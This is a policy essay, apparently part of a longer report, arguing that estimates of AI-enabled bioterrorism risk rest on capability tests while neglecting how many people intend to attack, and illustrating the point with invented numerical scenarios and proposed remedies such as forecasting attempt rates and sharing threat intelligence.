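Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training "if they were to try" to develop a weapon. That condition leaves open how many people would try. Anthropic's first reason for worrying about biological weapons in particular concerns consequences, because a virus could spread far beyond the first target. Its second concerns capability, because the necessary materials have become easier to get.

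Anthropic does address intent. It notes that terrorist groups have been quick to adopt other technologies, and says that governments have special knowledge of the "plans and intentions of threat actors". In effect, it proposes that developers find out what models can do and governments find out who might misuse them.

SecureBio, which tests AI models' biological abilities, reasons similarly in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. It says that dangerous biological work used to require years of training, which limited "the pool of potential threat actors", and that AI is now making parts of that expertise cheap and widely available. That is a good reason to expect more danger, but the danger may grow more slowly than the pool if the newly capable people are less inclined to attack, as in Righetti's AI scenario.

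A better argument for testing capability first is that risk depends on the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of success. If a model does not improve anyone's chance of success, it adds no risk whatever the attempt rate, unless it encourages people to try. A developer can therefore clear a weak model without knowing anything about intent. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the same asymmetry: a model that fails tests of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

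The argument for leaving intent out is weaker now than it was in 2023, because models have improved. When a developer can no longer rule out that its model helps people build bioweapons, the size of the risk depends on how many people are trying to build them, which the tests do not measure.

### Many users, changing motives and permanent releases

Another argument is that a popular AI system has so many users that even a tiny attempt rate could lead to an attack. Righetti's rate for people with neither a biology PhD nor a science degree is 0.01 attempts per million a year. Among a billion such users, ten would begin a serious attempt each year, and if 1% of them succeeded, there would be one successful attack every ten years. So a developer can't dismiss the risk just because nearly all its users are harmless. But if the attempt rate were a hundred times lower, which is still tiny, there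 would be one every thousand years. Having many users therefore makes it more important to know the attempt rate.

People also argue that intent can change faster than developers can build safeguards. A new movement might take up mass killing within months, and a developer that waited for evidence of this might have no reliable filters ready. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that such a movement appears and permanently raises the number of attempts tenfold. The expected number of attempts over the next ten years would then be about three times what today's rate implies. If people could use a model for ten years, a developer that relied on today's rate when deciding whether to release it would underestimate the risk.

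This is a good reason not to rely on the current level of intent, but also a reason to forecast intent instead of ignoring it. If the yearly chance of such a movement were 0.1%, the average over ten years would be only about 5% higher than today's. An assessment of capability alone would be the same in both cases.

### From a test score to a claim about risk

The most detailed criticism comes from Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, who asked whether the evidence justified the attention and resources going to AI and biological risk. Some of them work for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop AI models. They reviewed four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks:

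- A 2023 study by Soice and co-authors found that students could get worrying help, but did not compare this with what they could have found on the internet.
- A RAND study with 45 participants found no statistically significant improvement over the internet.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 trial also found no statistically significant improvement.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods.

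Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. They also argued that finding information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a test of planning does not measure how likely an attack is.

Their conclusion about the models is out of date because o3 later did better on the virology test. But their objection to the method still applies, since the test measures only one step.

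CSIS's report on AI-enabled bioterrorism moves from findings about capability to a conclusion about risk. It describes a trial in which one Anthropic employee, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 91% for a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had set 80% as the level that would indicate a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, although the average score was lower. From this and similar results, CSIS concludes that policymakers may soon have to confront bioterrorism by people with little technical background. That may be correct, but it also depends on how many such people want to attack, which an employee's test score doesn't measure.

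Official labels can have the same effect. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" risk. Bioterrorism researchers writing in The Decoder thought this label sounded more alarming than the risks OpenAI had described. According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but did not enable non-experts to create one.

Developers can reply that they state the limits of their tests. Anthropic calls its planning trials "imperfect proxies" for real attacks because they leave out access to materials and the attacker's persistence, among other things. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's post, but not of a policy that calls a capability level a "risk" level. A developer could prevent much of the confusion by reporting that people who tried would succeed twice as often, rather than that the risk had doubled.

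### What the critics leave out

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University. One contributor, Qi Haotian, argues that "contextual risk" needs attention as well as "capability risk". The danger depends partly on how much a model adds to an actor's existing skills and partly on the setting. He thinks AI tools for designing biological molecules are most dangerous where oversight of laboratories is weak and people can obtain materials across borders. If he is right, the same model could pose very different risks in two countries.

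Qi lists five dimensions of risk: the help a model gives relative to the actor's skills, the speed and scale of the harm, the difficulty of identifying the attacker, the combination of AI with sensitive fields such as biology, and weak governance. Motive is not among them. Peppin and colleagues include intention as the first link in the chain that leads to an attack, but when they recommend analysing the whole chain, they mention materials, skills and laboratories and propose no research on intention. Both criticisms would produce more realistic estimates of who could succeed, but they would not help an analyst estimate how many people will try.

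### Where attention goes

Organisations that focus on what they can measure may neglect ways of reducing intent or catching plotters. Recent policy advice gives this worry some support. CSIS recommends funding the government bodies that test AI models, evaluating AI tools for biological design, and improving the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio recommends giving independent evaluators access to models, standardising their tests, and keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users.

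The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) expresses threat as intent multiplied by capability, and warns that such formulas are only rules of thumb. Its executive summary recommends measures ranging from tests of AI models to public health plans. None is meant to reduce the number of people who want to attack, or to find those who do.

Some of these measures could affect plotters indirectly. A DNA supplier may expose a plotter by reporting a suspicious order, and identity checks on users may deter one. Papers about AI policy can also be expected to recommend AI measures, since police and intelligence agencies have their own budgets. The recommendations show a gap in the advice governments receive, but they are not evidence that any government has moved money from counterterrorism to testing models.

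The gap could still lead to poor decisions. In the invented example that introduced marginal risk, an AI system raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.0015 to 0.006 a year. Perfect safeguards on the system would bring the number back to 0.0015, a cut of 75%. If the police stopped half of all serious attempts instead, the number would fall to 0.003, a cut of 50%.

Safeguards look better in that comparison, but suppose half the novices switch to an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards. The safeguards would then cut the risk by only about 38%, while the police would still cut it by half. The police could also stop people who never use AI. An analyst who compares safeguards only with each other would not notice that policing might be the better investment.

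AI companies can reply that they cannot do police work. Anthropic's proposed division of labour addresses this, but only if somebody combines what developers know about capability with what governments know about intent. Developers publish their test results, while governments keep most of what they know about plotters secret, so public estimates tend to contain new evidence about capability and old guesses about intent.

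### Repeated warnings

By 2024, critics were using early warnings about AI and biological weapons as an argument against regulation. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), an article from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, says that banning open-source language models would have been "a severe overreaction". The article, which the Center for Data Innovation also published, stresses that a January 2024 RAND report "essentially reverses the tone" of RAND's first assessment a few months earlier.

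In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained that headlines made it seem that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted to use them. UNDEF's *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*, which appears to be an Argentine defence university's repost of their article, adds that people have very rarely used biological weapons. The article warns that hype rarely helps anyone manage the risk, but it does not treat the rarity of their use as a reason to ignore AI.

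Newer models have made the early warnings about capability look more reasonable, and ITIF's 2024 evidence is no longer a good guide. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* mentions a 2026 letter in which the heads of major AI companies warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons.

As with the record of past attacks, a few years without one would not prove such warnings wrong. But a warning that gives no probability is hard to check, and people may treat each year without an attack as evidence against it. Someone who had put the risk at about 1% a year could at least point out that they had expected a long wait.

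Repeated warnings can also make people overestimate a threat. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) describes how governments exaggerate threats from other states, and gives Iraq as an example. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials suggested that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and by the time of the invasion most Americans believed it already had them. Stigler regards the possibility that an opponent will not attack as "half the threat equation", and his checklist for sceptical analysts begins with the opponent's intent. Warnings about AI might lose credibility with some people and frighten others, and both reactions are more likely if the warnings cover only capability.

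### Which way the estimate errs

Leaving intent out can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose a trial finds that an AI system raises novices' success rate from 1% to 5%. An analyst assumes that novices will keep making one attempt a year and that no one else contributes to the risk. The analyst estimates that expected successful attacks will rise from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, a fivefold increase. The table, which also uses invented numbers, compares this estimate with the true figures under different conditions.

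| True condition | True change in successes a year | Error in the analyst's estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent is rare and fixed: novices make one attempt every 50 years | 0.0002 → 0.001 | Overstates the increase fiftyfold, but gets the ratio right | The AI system has few attempts to improve |
| Intent is concentrated among experts who need little help: they make one attempt every five years and succeed half the time, while novices make one every ten years | 0.101 → 0.105 | Overstates the increase tenfold, but understates total risk | Most of the risk comes from people the AI system does not help |
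| Intent rises with success: novices' attempts go from one a year to three | 0.01 → 0.15 | Understates the increase by a factor of 3.5 | There are more attempts, and each is more likely to succeed |
| Attackers prefer other weapons unless the success rate is above 10% | 0 → 0 | Overstates the increase | Nobody switches to biological weapons at 5% |
| A state is already capable: it would succeed 90% of the time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking each year | 0.0009 → 0.0009 from the state | Overstates AI's effect if applied to the state, but leaves out the state's own risk | The state's restraint depends on intent, not ability |

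As models improve, the error can change from an overestimate to an underestimate. In the fourth row, suppose a later model raises the success rate to 15% and ten people a year then switch from other weapons. The true figure would jump from zero to 1.5 successes a year, but the analyst, still assuming one attempt a year, would estimate 0.15, a tenth of the true figure.

The state in the last row could also become ten times as dangerous without any change in technology if its chance of deciding to attack rose to 1 in 100, and a test of an AI model would not detect that increase.

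Several of these conditions can hold at once. If novices make one attempt every 50 years, and their attempts triple when success becomes more likely, the true risk rises from 0.0002 to 0.003 a year. The analyst has then overstated the absolute increase about fourteenfold and understated the relative increase threefold. So someone who says capability tests exaggerate the danger and someone who says they underestimate it could both be right.

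### Remedies

Zhang's proposal that developers specify the attacker before testing would make their results easier to compare. It would also stop developers from redefining the attacker after an unwelcome result. But the attacker attributes Zhang proposes don't include motive, so developers would also have to state how many such people they expect to attempt an attack.

The *Planned Obsolescence* post recommends agreeing in advance which test results would justify burdensome action. It suggests a demanding trial in which non-experts, half of them with access to AI, would each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. They would have to do all the work themselves, including the planning and buying the equipment. This would address much of Peppin and colleagues' objection, because the trial would cover most steps in the chain instead of one. But the participants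 would have agreed to take part, so the trial would not measure intent.

Publishing a range of attempt rates would let readers turn a capability result into an estimate of absolute risk. Righetti has done this, and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys show that experts will put numbers on the overall risk. The ranges are wide, but they can still be useful for making a decision.

Suppose an AI system adds one percentage point to attackers' chance of success, and a successful attack does $100 billion of damage on average. The system then adds $1 billion to the expected damage from each attempt. A safeguard that removes this increase and costs $100 million a year is worthwhile if there is more than one attempt every ten years. If the published range is 0.5 to 50 attempts a year, the safeguard is worthwhile throughout the range. If the range is 0.01 to 1, the decision depends on which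 part of it is most plausible, and people who disagree about the safeguard can see that they disagree about the number of attempts.

Sharing threat intelligence could narrow the ranges. Anthropic wants partnerships that combine governments' understanding of attackers with companies' knowledge of AI. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including examples of their requests, their likely aims and possibly their identities. A company could then learn whether a user it had banned was already under investigation, and investigators could notice someone moving from one company's model to another's. But estimates of the attempt rate would improve only if governments and companies shared totals as well as individual cases.

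The US and China would face political obstacles to sharing the names of suspects. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange about technical practices, including ways to prevent weapons-related misuse. Sharing suspects' names would require more trust than such an exchange.

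Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because attackers could use whichever systems had the weakest rules. Sharing intelligence would also do little to reduce the danger from states, since a government with a secret weapons programme would have no reason to report itself.
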